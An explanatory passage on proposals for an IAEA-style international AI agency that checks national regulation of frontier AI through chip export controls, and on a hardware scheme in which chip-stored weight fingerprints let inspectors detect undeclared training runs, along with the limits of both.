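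Many proposals take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons, and it can report violations to the UN Security Council. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors. Under Belfield's 2024 proposal, an AI agency would similarly check each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries that failed to meet its standard couldn't import advanced chips. This is more realistic than a world body that approves every model, because governments would keep the final decision and the agency would need far fewer specialists.

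The agency would depend on the few countries that control the supply of chips, mainly the United States and its allies. China would have little reason to accept an agency that the United States could use to cut off its chip supply, and it is building its own chips. The agency could also miss secret work. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the sites Iraq had declared but did not find a secret weapons programme elsewhere.

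Hardware could help inspectors find undeclared training. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described a system in which each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights it was working on. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The developer would have to account for each one with training records, and the inspectors could rerun parts of the training to check them. If a country used 10% of its chips for a secret run, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those chips about 96% of the time.

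The method needs chips with secure records and a reliable list of where they all are. Neither exists on the necessary scale, and an owner with enough time might tamper with a chip. Even a perfect system would show only how much training took place and whether it followed the declared procedure. Two rival governments could use it to confirm that neither was breaking a limit on large training runs, but they would still need people to judge whether anybody understood the models that the permitted runs produced.
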